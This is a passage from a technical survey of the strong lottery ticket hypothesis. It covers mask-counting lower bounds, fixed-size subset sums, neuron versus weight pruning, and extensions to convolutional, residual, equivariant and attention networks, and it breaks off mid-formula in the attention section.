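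The correction made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on the much larger ImageNet, though Ramanujan and colleagues published the comparison only as a graph. The ImageNet result is hard to explain by a shrinking signal, because the ResNets they used there normalise the signal after every convolution, which cancels almost any constant factor in the convolution's weights. The final classification layer isn't normalised this way, so the benefit may have come from larger scores during the search.

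The shape of the weight distribution also mattered, and a scaling factor cannot change it. Ramanujan and colleagues compared normally distributed weights with weights of a single size and random signs, at equal variance. On ImageNet, the single-size weights raised accuracy from 61.7% to 68.6% for a ResNet-50 and from 68.0% to 73.3% for a wider version.

Fischer and colleagues later added a fitted output factor to edge-popup and updated it after every training epoch. They tested this method with networks of depth 5 and width 100. One task was to learn the function max(0, x + 0.5) from noisy examples. Rescaling the output consistently reduced the error when the ticket kept very few weights, and nonzero biases reduced it by orders of magnitude.

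In the other task, the networks had to assign each point to one of four elliptical rings. With only 1% of the weights kept, the combination of rescaling, nonzero biases and He initialisation beat every alternative by more than 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, however, nonzero biases made no significant difference. Fischer and colleagues also found that most layers in the tickets of an image-reconstruction network had kept no biases.

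Scaled initialisation is still in use. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, drew the frozen weights of their convolutional networks from the scaled distribution of Ramanujan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they reached 83.1% accuracy after deleting 91.5% of the weights in a ResNet-50, and 88% after deleting 90.5% of the weights in a wider network. They did not repeat the search without scaling, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Their search also determines k, the fraction of weights kept, so the exact value of √(1/k) is unknown when the weights are drawn.

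## How large the random network must be and how sparse the ticket is

The constructions so far give a sufficient width for the source. We can also find a lower bound on its size by counting its possible masks. A source with m random weights has only 2^m masks, so if the targets greatly outnumber the masks, most targets have no match.

### Counting masks against targets

Pensia and colleagues made this argument for very simple targets, the linear maps x → Wx, where W is a d×d matrix with operator norm at most 1. If any two matrices in a collection are more than 2ε apart in operator norm, no pruned network can be within ε of both, because the two would then be within 2ε of each other. Each mask can therefore match at most one matrix in the collection.

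Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on the size of the collection. If we add matrices until no more fit, every W is within 2ε of a chosen matrix, so balls of radius 2ε around the chosen matrices cover the whole ball of radius 1. A d×d matrix has d² entries, so each small ball has (2ε)^(d²) times the volume of the large one, and covering the large ball takes at least (1/(2ε))^(d²) small balls. For d = 1 and ε = 0.01, covering the numbers from −1 to 1 with intervals of length 0.04 takes 50 intervals. For d = 100 and the same ε, the collection has at least 50^10,000 matrices.

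Different draws of the weights offer different functions, but never more than 2^m at once. Suppose the collection had 1,000 targets and the source only 400 masks. Every draw would leave at least 600 targets unmatched, so the average target would have at most a 40% chance of a match, and at least one target would do no better than that average. If every target is to have a chance of at least one half, there must be at least half as many masks as targets:

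2^m ≥ ½ (1/2ε)^(d²), or m ≥ d² log₂(1/2ε) − 1.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 56,400 random weights. A two-layer source with s hidden neurons has 200s weights, so s must be more than 282. The argument does not depend on the distribution of the weights, so changing the initialisation cannot reduce this number.

The construction of Pensia and colleagues needs a width of order d log(d/ε), while the lower bound is of order d log(1/ε). The extra log d arises because the construction approximates each weight more accurately than most targets require. For example, a 100×100 target matrix of independent random entries has norm about 1 if their standard deviation is 0.05, and an error matrix of the same kind has norm about 0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.0005. To keep the error at that level, typical weights therefore need to be accurate to about one part in 100, whatever d is. The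 construction allows for weights anywhere between −1 and 1 and for errors that all add together, so it needs each weight to within about 0.000001.

### The mask as stored information

Writing down W to an accuracy of 0.01 would take a similar number of bits, roughly six for each of its 10,000 weights. A trained network stores this information in its weights. The random weights of a source contain no information about the target, and a computer can regenerate them from a seed. The mask must therefore contain everything that distinguishes one target from another, and it has only one bit per random weight. At ε = 0.01, pruning needs at least 5.6 random weights for each target weight, and every halving of ε raises this minimum by one.

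Subset sums can come close to this limit. In an experiment, Kumar and colleagues drew whole numbers uniformly between −M and M and found that about 1.5 log M of them were enough for some subset to add up exactly to a given target. Reaching all 2M + 1 targets takes at least log₂(2M + 1) numbers, so the result was within a factor of about 1.5 of the minimum. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025), an earlier paper by Kumar and Natale, cites work in statistical physics showing that random problems of this kind have a phase transition, an abrupt change in whether solutions exist.

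The counting bound is much weaker for deep targets. A target with ten layers of width 100 has 100,000 weights, but the lower bound on the source's size is still only 56,400 weights because it is based only on counting linear maps. Improving it would require counting the well-separated functions that a ten-layer network can compute. Counting weight settings would not work, because different settings can give the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged.

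A deep source network also weakens the bound on width. With ten layers, 73 neurons in each hidden layer are enough to provide 56,400 weights, but a layer that narrow cannot pass on 100 independent inputs. Pensia and colleagues therefore call their bounds tight only for constant depth.

### Why ordinary tickets are not sparse

Lueker's theorem guarantees that some subset has nearly the right sum, but it doesn't limit the subset's size. Most subsets of a list contain about half of its members. For example, 74% of the 1,048,576 subsets of 20 numbers have between 8 and 12 members. A mask chosen only for its sums will therefore usually keep about half of the candidate connections.

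A better proof could not make these tickets much sparser without a larger source. Let the density ρ be the fraction of the source's weights that the mask keeps. For ρ up to ½, there are at most 2^(mH(ρ)) masks with density ρ or less, where

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

is the binary entropy. It gives the number of bits that a mask of density ρ can store per weight: 1 at density 0.5, 0.47 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01. Sparse masks must still distinguish all the targets, so the source needs at least 1/H(ρ) times as many weights as before. Natale and colleagues use a similar count to show that if a source is only a constant factor larger than the minimum, its tickets must keep a constant fraction of its weights.

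For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the count gives these minimum sizes:

| Density of the ticket | Weights in the source | Weights in the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56,400 | 28,200 |
| 0.1 | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 699,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.9 million | 4,900 |

Lowering the density from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the source 12 times larger but the ticket only four times smaller. In the last two rows, the ticket has fewer weights than the target's 10,000. A counting argument doesn't rule this out, because the position of each kept weight also stores about 8 bits at density 0.01. The subset sum constructions cannot produce a ticket this small, because they keep at least one weight for every target weight that is not close to zero.

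### Sums with a fixed number of terms

Natale and colleagues proved the first existence theorem that covers the whole range of densities. They replaced the random subset sum problem with the random fixed-size subset sum problem, which requires exactly k of the n random numbers to add up to within ε of a target z. For k ≤ n/2 and any z between −√k and √k, they show that such a subset exists with at least some constant probability if

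n H(k/n) ≥ log₂(k/ε).

The left-hand side is roughly the logarithm of the number of subsets of size k. The right-hand side reflects the probability that a given subset's sum lands within ε of the target z. The sum of k uniform numbers is typically of size √k, so this probability is of order ε/√k. With fewer than about √k/ε subsets, probably none would have a sum that close to z.

For ε = 0.0001, the condition gives the following numbers:

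| Numbers kept, k | Numbers needed, n |
|---|---|
| 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 2 | 106 |
| 1 | about 3,700 |

Keeping five numbers instead of eight costs almost nothing, but going from two to one makes the list 35 times longer.

Overlaps between subsets are again the difficulty, and the proof handles them with the second moment method. If Y is the number of subsets that hit the target, then

P(Y > 0) ≥ (E[Y])² / E[Y²].

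It is therefore enough to show that when one subset hits, a second subset chosen at random is at most a constant factor more likely to hit. There are three cases:

- If the subsets differ in a fixed fraction of their members, the second still contains many fresh numbers, and its chance remains of order ε/√k.
- If they share nearly all their members, the chance can rise to order ε, but so large an overlap has a probability of order at most 1/√k.
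- If they are identical, the second certainly hits. This has probability one divided by the number of subsets, which the condition on n makes small enough.

Covering every z at once with probability 1 − ε replaces log₂(k/ε) with a constant times its square. Natale and colleagues then use these sums in the two-layers-for-one construction. For a target with L layers of width d, they give the source 2n hidden neurons per input, where

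n = c log₂²(2Ld²ρn/ε) / H(ρ)

and c is an unspecified constant. With high probability, this source contains a ticket of density at most ρ for every target with operator norms at most 1. Without c the formula gives no absolute sizes, but its ratios are close to those in the table of minimum sizes. A density of 0.01 instead of 0.5 again takes a source about 12 times larger and makes the ticket about a quarter of the size.

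At a constant density, the result matches the theorem of Pensia and colleagues except for an extra logarithmic factor. The theorem of Malach and colleagues is at the other extreme, with a ticket about as large as the target but an enormous source network. For n of order (d²L/ε)², Natale and colleagues derive a density of ε/(d²L). Their formula allows a much lower density at that size, about (ε/(d²L))² times a logarithmic factor. At this lower density, the ticket is larger than the target only by a logarithmic factor.

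They also adapt the counting argument to prove a lower bound. If every linear map with norm up to √k has a ticket with k weights in total, the source needs at least (d²/2) log₂(k/ε)/H(k/m) weights. The existence theorem covers a narrower class of targets, but the lower bound depends only logarithmically on the norm.

A practical search must also decide how many weights to keep in each layer. Christopherson and colleagues point out that existence theorems imply only that some good combination of layer densities exists. Even a source with 100 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 100 outputs has 30,001 possible counts in each of its two weight matrices, or about 900 million combinations. The fixed-size theorem partly answers this criticism, because every sum has exactly k terms, which fixes the density of every second layer. But the theorem holds only for sources that are large enough, and its constant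 is unknown.

### Letting the weights move

A source can be smaller than the counting bound only if something besides the mask stores part of the information. The weights themselves could do so if they were allowed to change slightly. Xiong, Liao and Kyrillidis (2022), in *Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with ε-perturbation*, let each random weight move by up to h. They use two groups of random numbers for each target weight, of sizes proportional to

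log(1/ε) / log(5/4 + h/2) and log(1/ε) / (1 + h).

Both groups shrink slowly as h grows. At h = 0.1 they are 15% and 9% smaller than at h = 0. At h = 1, which is half the width of the weights' range, they are smaller by factors of 2.5 and 2.

The guarantee is also weak for small movements. The failure probability in the theorem includes the term exp(−K max(h, ε)), where K is the size of the first group. If h = 0.001 and ε is no larger, K must be about 14,000 to bring this term below one in a million.

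A simpler argument gives a stronger result. It reserves one random weight that is always kept. By Lueker's theorem, others can be chosen so that the total is within h of the target weight, and moving the reserved weight by the remaining difference makes the sum exact. The number of random weights depends on log(1/h) and the failure probability, but no longer on ε. However, the moved weights must be stored because a seed cannot regenerate them, and the subnetwork is no longer a strong ticket.

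Xiong and colleagues also tested whether training finds useful movements of the weights. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST, drawing the initial weights uniformly between −½ and ½ and preventing each weight from moving further than h. They then used edge-popup to choose which weights to delete, and tried deleting several different fractions of them.

| Largest movement h | Best accuracy | Weights deleted at the best accuracy | Accuracy with 80% deleted |
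|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 50% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 40% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 93% | none | 68% |
| 0.1 | 96% | none | 77% |
| 0.4 | 98% | none or 10% | 17% |

Pruning worked well with small weight movements, but from h = 0.05 upward it no longer improved the best accuracy. At h = 0.4, deleting 80% of the weights ruined the network, probably because training had made the weights depend on one another.

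### Redrawing deleted weights

During a search, deleted weights take up memory without contributing to the output. In *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization*, Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) replace some deleted weights with new random values at regular intervals during the search. In their theorem, each weight can take up to R random values in turn. If R is large enough, two hidden neurons per input suffice, however small ε is.

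The proof returns to the idea of waiting for one good neuron, but with the roles of the two weights reversed. It uses the identity

wx = wσ(x) − wσ(−x),

so the incoming weights must be close to 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights close to w and −w. The incoming weights no longer depend on w, so the same two neurons can serve every output. Each weight only has to be redrawn until it lands near its required value. The theorem requires

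R > (8Ld/ε) √(d log(2Ld²/δ)).

For a single target layer with d = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 3 million values per weight. The published proof sketch treats the R² pairs of incoming and outgoing values at a neuron as independent, although the pairs share values. Waiting for each weight separately takes about 12 million for the same accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that the squares of the weights in each target layer add up to at most 1. This is much stricter than a limit on the operator norm. The 100×100 identity matrix has operator norm 1, but its squared entries add up to 100.

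Redrawing weights still requires storing information. Recording which of 3 million values a weight ended up with takes about 22 bits. Chijiwa and colleagues note that saving their network in the usual way would take R seeds and R masks. Judging by the number of combinations alone, far fewer redraws could be enough. With 200 hidden neurons there are 40,000 weights, and even two possible values for each, plus the option of deleting it, give more than enough combinations for ε = 0.01. Whether subset sums could reduce the number of redraws that far is an open question.

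In their experiments, Chijiwa and colleagues redrew weights far less often, replacing a tenth of the deleted ones about once per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data. This gave higher accuracy than edge-popup alone in networks from a quarter to twice the usual width, and the gains were large in the narrow ones.

### Fixing part of the mask in advance

Another way to reduce the computation a search needs is to choose part of the mask at random beforehand. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz proved in 2023 that strong tickets still exist after the source network is randomly pruned. If each connection survives with probability p, the required width is proportional to 1/log(1/(1 − p)). Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.1 requires a source network 6.6 times as wide.

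Random pruning also sets a minimum sparsity, because pruning 90% of the source network's weights leaves only tickets that are at least 90% sparse. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues avoid this limit in *Partial Search in a Frozen Network is Enough to Find a Strong Lottery Ticket* (2024) by also locking some randomly chosen weights, which the mask must keep. They prove that a wide enough source network still contains a ticket.

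The locked weights add an unwanted random number to each subset sum, but the free weights can cancel it. If 50 out of 100 uniform numbers are locked, their sum is typically about 4 in size. The other 50 include about 25 positive numbers averaging ½ and about 25 negative numbers averaging −½, so their subset sums can range from about −12 to 12. The proof uses one group of free weights to cancel the locked sum and another to approximate the target weight. The number of weights required still grows with log(1/ε).

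The frozen part of the mask is random and contains no information about the target, so this method cannot make the source smaller. If 70% of the mask is frozen, the free 30% must encode all 56,400 bits from the earlier example. The source then needs at least 188,000 weights, or a two-layer width of 941.

Freezing reduces search effort and storage. An ordinary mask that keeps 20% of the weights compresses to about 0.72 bits per weight. To reach the same density with 70% of the weights frozen, Otsuka and colleagues delete 65% and lock 5%, and the search then keeps half of the remaining 30%. A seed can regenerate the frozen part, so only the mask for the free part needs storing, which takes 0.30 bits per weight of the source network. In their experiments with a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy was also highest when the search kept about half of the free weights, the fraction that allows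 the most possible masks.

On CIFAR-10, freezing 40% of that network's mask had little effect on accuracy, and freezing 70% lowered it by about 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, deleting 65% of the weights and locking 5% gave more accurate tickets than deleting 70% at random, with the same number of free weights. The theorem does not explain this advantage, since it shows only that tickets exist in both cases.

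## Deleting whole neurons instead of single weights

A mask that deletes single weights leaves zeros scattered through the matrices, which do little to speed up computation on ordinary hardware. A program must store the position of every remaining weight and read from scattered places in memory, which can cancel much of the speedup from doing fewer multiplications. Structured pruning deletes whole units instead. Removing a neuron deletes one row of its layer's weight matrix and one column of the next layer's, leaving smaller dense matrices that can be multiplied faster without special software.

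Deleting neurons gives this speed but usually loses more accuracy than deleting single weights, for the same number of remaining weights, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021). Da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023), in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets*, cite experiments on trained networks in which deleting neurons removed about 70% of the weights without much harm, compared with 95% for deleting single weights. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) suggests this is because all the weights in a deleted unit have to be unimportant.

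Deleting whole neurons also makes existence proofs harder. In the earlier constructions, the mask first reduced each hidden neuron to a single input, then selected a subset of neurons for each output. If the mask can only keep or delete whole neurons, each remaining neuron keeps all its random weights. With uniform weights and ten inputs, the chance that every incoming weight is within 0.01 of its required value is about 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

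### Choosing neurons and training the output layer

Malach and colleagues worked out what neuron pruning can achieve in a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

where ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum that enters hidden neuron i. They compared it with the random features model, in which the hidden weights wᵢ stay random and one trains only the output weights uᵢ. Training is then just linear regression on the outputs of the hidden neurons. They proved that the two methods are equally powerful, up to a polynomial increase in width.

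Deleting neurons from a random network gives a random features model in which each deleted neuron has output weight zero. Training the output layer of the same random network can therefore do at least as well as pruning its neurons.

For the other direction, suppose that training the output weights of n random hidden neurons usually gives a small loss, with no weight larger than M in magnitude. Malach and colleagues take a much wider source network and divide its hidden neurons into m blocks of n. Training a block's output weights would give values vᵢ, but its actual output weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. The proof keeps neuron i of a block only if its random output weight is close to vᵢ/M.

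If the window of accepted values always extends from vᵢ/M towards zero, it stays within the range of the random weights, so every neuron survives with the same probability p. A pruned block loses almost all its neurons and does not resemble the trained block, but on average it computes about p/M times the trained block's function. Adding up many blocks makes the random variation relatively small. The average of the trained functions is itself a good predictor, because its squared error is at most the average of their squared errors.

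For example, let M = 1, and suppose the first neuron in each of 2,000 blocks should have output weight 0.6. A random weight falls between 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.05, so about 100 of these neurons survive. Their output weights average 0.55 and add up to about 55. Multiplying the output by 1/100 gives about 0.55, which differs from the target of 0.6 by less than the window's width of 0.1.

That factor is the output constant in the theorem, which guarantees a small loss for λg̃, where g̃ is the pruned network and λ is a positive number. Malach and colleagues omit λ when they summarise the result as an equivalence, but the proof as written needs it for numerical predictions. Choosing neurons with smaller output weights can remove it. Keeping only neurons with output weights between 0.005 and 0.006 leaves about 100 from 200,000 blocks, and their weights add up to 0.55 without rescaling.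 This makes the source network 100 times wider, but its width is still polynomial.

The polynomial is large. For ReLUs with n = 100, M = 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula requires about 2.5·10¹⁹ blocks. If the source only has to fit a fixed data set, the width it needs depends on the number of examples and on how differently random neurons respond to them, but not on the number of inputs. The proof also gives a pruning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, since finding the trained weights of each block is only a regression.

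### A single neuron can be out of reach

Neuron pruning is equivalent to learning with random features, so it shares their weaknesses. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with a linear target ⟨w*, x⟩ in d dimensions and linear features. Any linear combination of 50 random vectors lies in the 50-dimensional space they span. If d = 100, a fixed target vector w* typically has about half of its squared length outside that space, and no choice of coefficients can recover that part.

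For a ReLU neuron the cost can be exponential. Yehudai and Shamir consider the target σ(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*), where the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, w* has length d³ and the bias b* can be as large as 6d⁴ + 1. They prove that for some such bias, a random features model with r features and a mean squared error of at most 1/50 must, with high probability, satisfy

r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(κd) / (200d⁴),

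where κ is a positive constant that they do not calculate. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient has to grow exponentially with d.

The proof sums about 6d² shifted ReLUs to form a wave that rises and falls along the direction of w*. In high dimensions, a wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any fixed function, and therefore almost none with features drawn independently of that direction. Combining these features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot approximate the wave. If such combinations could closely approximate every shifted ReLU, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one ReLU they cannot closely approximate.

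If the output weights of the pruned source network are at most 1, the coefficients are at most the output constant λ. The bound then requires the width times λ to be exponential, so neuron pruning might still have worked without exponential width if λ were large enough. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) ruled this out in *Approximate is Good Enough* by proving that the number of features must be exponential whatever the coefficients.

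Yehudai and Shamir's version requires very high relative accuracy. When the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, the allowed root-mean-square error is about 0.14/d³, or 1.4·10⁻⁷ for d = 100 inputs. Their theorem does not rule out a rough approximation with few neurons. Weight pruning, however, can reach such high accuracy without a much wider network, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Malach and colleagues conclude that deleting weights is strictly more powerful than deleting neurons.

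### Subset sums of vectors

Da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale nevertheless proved a positive result for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers with several channels, such as red, green and blue. A filter is a small array of weights that slides over the grid and produces one output channel. Filters act as the neurons, and deleting one also deletes the weights applied to its channel in the next layer.

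The source uses two layers for each target layer, and the first layer of each pair has filters that cover a single grid point. Only two kinds of deletion are allowed, both in that first layer:

- contiguous blocks of weights, in a fixed pattern that leaves each filter reading only one input channel;
- whole filters, together with the matching channels of the second layer.

The second layer keeps every weight applied to a surviving channel. If it has c filters of s×s weights per channel, each surviving first-layer filter contributes its one remaining weight v times a vector of D = s²c random weights. The target's weights for the same input channel also form a vector of D numbers. Choosing which filters to keep is a multidimensional random subset sum problem, in which a subset of these scaled vectors must have a sum close to the target vector in all D entries.

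The earlier table with three hidden neurons and two outputs shows how much harder it is to match the targets by deleting whole neurons. With weight pruning, each output used a different pair of neurons, and both came within 0.03 of their targets. If both outputs must use the same neurons, the best choice is neuron 3 alone, which misses the targets by 0.20 and 0.12.

Existing theorems about sums of random vectors did not apply, because the D entries of each vector share the factor v. If v is tiny, all D entries are likely to be tiny. Da Cunha and colleagues first fix the factors v₁, …, v_k of a subset of k vectors. The entries of the sum are then independent and normally distributed, each with variance v₁² + … + v_k². Because the weights are standard normal, this variance is close to k for large k, and the sum behaves almost like a vector of independent normal numbers.

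The chance that one subset of k vectors hits the target within ε in every entry is therefore of order (ε/√k)^D, up to a constant to the power D. The second moment method then controls the overlaps between subsets, as it did for fixed-size sums of single numbers. It shows that about D⁴ log(D/ε) vectors give a constant chance of success. To make success likely for every target in every layer, the source needs 2n first-layer filters per input channel, where

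n ≥ C D⁵ log²(D c₀ L/ε).

Here c₀ is the number of input channels of the target layer, L is the target's depth and C is an unspecified constant.

This was the first non-exponential bound for structured pruning in deep networks, but it is far from practical. For 3×3 filters and 64 output channels, D is 576 and D⁵ is about 6·10¹³. The corresponding factor in the original conference version was about 10¹⁷. Da Cunha and colleagues conjecture that the number of vectors needed is closer to linear in D. They ran no experiments because solving such problems directly would take too much computation.

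The theorem also requires the absolute values of all weights in a target layer to add up to at most 1. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, so their average absolute value can be at most 0.00003.

### The price of accuracy when only neurons can go

The lower bound of Yehudai and Shamir relies on a large bias, so it left open whether neurons without biases are easier to imitate. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*. Their target is a single neuron σ(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* has length √d and the inputs fill a ball of some fixed radius greater than 2. They start from a two-layer network with no biases and standard normal hidden weights, and pruning can delete only whole hidden neurons.

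They prove two lower bounds on the source's width, both up to unspecified constants:

| Output weights of the source | Width needed for error of order ε |
|---|---|
| All equal to 1, or random with sizes bounded away from zero | The smaller of d/ε and an exponential in d |
| Standard normal | √d · log d / ε |

The first bound holds for a particular target, except with a probability that is exponentially small in d. The second holds for every target of length √d, with any chosen probability below 1. Ferré and colleagues compare this with the result of Pensia and colleagues, who delete single weights and need a width of order d log(d/ε). Halving ε doubles the lower bound for neurons but adds only about d to the width for weights.

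The proof of the second bound looks at the networks along straight lines in input space. On such a line, the target is zero up to some point and then rises, so its graph has one kink. Each hidden neuron also has one kink, at a position that depends only on its incoming weights. If none of these positions is within ε/√d of the target's kink, the pruned network's graph is a straight line there, and the network misses the target by at least ε/4.

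Each kink position is a ratio of two independent, normally distributed numbers. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, it falls close enough with probability about 0.0006, so it takes about 1,600 neurons on average to get one close enough kink. The proof uses 99 lines and needs a close enough kink for each, which raises the number of neurons to roughly 7,200. This increase is the source of the factor log d.

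For the first bound, Ferré and colleagues also use the fact that every unwanted kink must cancel against others. They add neurons to the subset one at a time and count the kinks that remain. A new neuron is more likely to create a kink than to cancel one, so the chance of ending with none falls exponentially as the subset grows. The kinks must cancel on d/2 separate lines, which makes success even less likely.

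The required width may be much larger. The simplest strategy is to keep one neuron whose weight vector points in nearly the right direction. In 100 dimensions, a random vector is within 0.1 radians of a given direction with probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Ferré and colleagues prove that this strategy needs a width exponential in the dimension d, and they conjecture that no other choice of neurons does essentially better as d grows.

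But the exponential gap in ε compares two slightly different networks. In Pensia and colleagues' construction, a ReLU on the output neuron creates the target's kink. Ferré and colleagues' source network ends in a plain sum, and there even weight pruning needs a width of order 1/ε. For example, take the target σ(x₁ + x₂) on inputs (t, 1), where its kink is at t = −1. A hidden neuron with weights a and b has its kink at t = −b/a, and deleting one of the weights only moves the kink to 0 or removes it. Some neuron must therefore have b/a very close to 1 before pruning.

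A ReLU at the output would also make neuron pruning easier, because no hidden neuron would need a kink in exactly the right place. The kinks of the remaining neurons would still have to cancel, so a large gap probably remains. The theorems do not establish whether it does when the output weights have both signs.

The positive result of da Cunha and colleagues falls outside this setting, which is why its width can grow as slowly as log²(1/ε). A ReLU follows their second source layer wherever one follows the target layer, and their block pattern reduces each filter to one input channel before any whole filter is deleted. The kinks of such filters all lie where that input is zero, and filters for positive and negative inputs can cancel them. Because the block pattern is the same for every target and every random draw, one could build the source without the connections it removes and then delete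 only whole filters. The difficulty therefore seems to come from random neurons that mix all their inputs.

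## Convolutions, attention and low-precision weights

Pensia and colleagues proved their theorem for fully connected networks and left the convolutional case open. In a fully connected layer, each weight connects one input to one output, so the mask can handle each weight separately. Convolutional networks use one weight in many places, attention multiplies two learned matrices together, and low-precision networks allow each weight only a few values. Each of these features breaks a step of the proof and requires a different fix.

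### Filters that slide over an image

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every point of an image, so its full weight matrix contains many copies of each filter weight. If the mask kept some copies and deleted others, the layer would apply different filters at different points and would no longer be a convolution. The mask therefore has to act on the filter itself, so that deleting a weight removes every copy.

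Subset sums still work because convolution is linear. Suppose several channels contain multiples λ₁x, λ₂x, … of the same image x, and the next layer applies the filters V₁, V₂, … to them. Adding up the results gives

V₁ ∗ (λ₁x) + V₂ ∗ (λ₂x) + … = (λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + …) ∗ x,

where ∗ denotes convolution. The filters act together as a single filter, and each entry of that filter is a separate subset sum.

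The earlier table with three hidden neurons and two outputs also applies here if the incoming weights are read as the multipliers λ and each neuron's two outgoing weights as the entries of its filter. The same masks then approximate a target filter with two entries. A 3×3 filter has nine entries to approximate, and all nine can use the same block of channels.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Convolutional Neural Networks* (da Cunha, Natale and Viennot, 2022) gave the first proof for convolutional networks. The random source network is larger than the target by a logarithmic factor, and the proof requires non-negative inputs. This is because the first source layer has full-sized filters and the second has single-entry filters, so the ReLU between them acts on a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. If the pixels are non-negative and the filter entries are positive, this sum is never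 negative and the ReLU does not change it. However, standard preprocessing often subtracts the average from an image, which produces pixels of both signs.

*Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) removed this restriction by reversing the order. The mask reduces every filter in the first source layer to one entry, so each channel outputs σ(λx) and the ReLU acts on each pixel separately. As in the fully connected proof, λ is positive in one group of channels and negative in another. The second layer keeps its full-sized filters.

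For a target of depth L with c channels per layer, the source has depth 2L, and its wide layers need on the order of c log(N/min(ε′, δ)) channels. N is the number of nonzero target weights, and ε′ is the final error ε divided by a bound on how much an error can grow in later layers. Filter size affects the number of channels only through the logarithm. Burkholz bounds the error at each output pixel separately, so image size does not matter unless the network ends with a fully connected layer that takes in all the pixels at once.

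### Skip connections

In a residual network, a skip connection carries the input x of a block past the block's layers and adds it to their output, giving x + f(x). In a source of depth 2L, a skip over two target layers would have to pass over four source layers, so the source's residual blocks could not be the same size as the target's.

Burkholz's one-layer-for-one construction solves this problem. Each source layer after the first imitates one target layer, so skip connections can start and end at the corresponding layers. The construction makes many copies of every channel, and a skip connection can add each copy from the earlier layer to a copy in the later one. An ordinary skip connection has no weights to prune.

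A skip connection also passes on errors. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, an error in the block's input can reach the output through both f and the skip, so the block can double it. Ten such blocks could multiply an error by 1,024, which adds about 7 to the logarithm in the width.

Burkholz tested the construction on two trained and pruned target networks, an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a residual network (ResNet-22) trained on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet, she sampled the errors from 100,000 solved subset sum problems instead of solving a problem for every weight.

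| Target | Target accuracy | Average ticket accuracy | Target weights | Ticket weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 98.8% | 98.72% | 945 | 4,386 |
| ResNet-22, ReLU | 80.68% | 80.32% | 31,069 | 1,058,140 |
| ResNet-22, tanh | 80.86% | 80.48% | 64,491 | 2,193,086 |
| ResNet-22, sigmoid | 72.66% | 69% | 116,048 | 3,934,621 |

The ResNet tickets have about 34 weights for each target weight. Burkholz used blocks of 15 random numbers and accepted the first small subset with an error of at most 0.01. These subsets contained 2.3 numbers on average, and each layer also needs 15 copies of every channel, which gives 15 × 2.3 ≈ 34. The tickets still look sparse by the usual measure, the fraction of weights kept, because the source has 15² = 225 weights for each possible connection in the target. The fraction kept is only 15% of the fraction of target weights that are nonzero.

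### Networks built to respect a symmetry

A convolution is equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. Other networks are equivariant to rotations or to changes in the order of a list. In general, a layer f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x.

Take a layer that receives 100 numbers whose order carries no meaning. If reordering the inputs must simply reorder the outputs, a linear layer can only compute

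yᵢ = αxᵢ + β(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀).

Its matrix has 10,000 entries but only two free coefficients, α and β. Deleting α or β everywhere it appears preserves the symmetry, but deleting a single entry would break it by singling out one input.

Ferbach, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a general proof in *A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They write every equivariant layer as a combination of fixed basis matrices, and the mask deletes only coefficients. The basis for the first source layer must include the identity matrix, which is the α part of the example. The mask keeps only the identity coefficients in that layer, so each channel again contains a multiple of the input, and a ReLU is then applied to each entry. In the second layer, approximating each target coefficient becomes a subset sum problem.

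The source has depth 2L, and its number of channels exceeds the target's by a factor of

C log(n n′ b L / min(ε, δ)),

where n and n′ are the numbers of channels entering and leaving the target layer and b measures the size of the basis. This is about the same width as in the fully connected theorem, but each pair of channels has far fewer random numbers: two instead of 10,000 in the example. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic dependence on ε is necessary. With shifts as the symmetry, their theorem covers convolutional networks, and with no symmetry it covers fully connected ones. They built tickets for networks that respect rotations and for networks that process graphs. Natale and colleagues later proved their guarantee on sparsity for equivariant networks too.

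### Attention needs no extra layer

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes in a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_T, one for each word or piece of a word. Its attention layers combine information from different positions. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position k is

(xᵢᵀW_Q)(xₖᵀW_K)ᵀ / √d_K,

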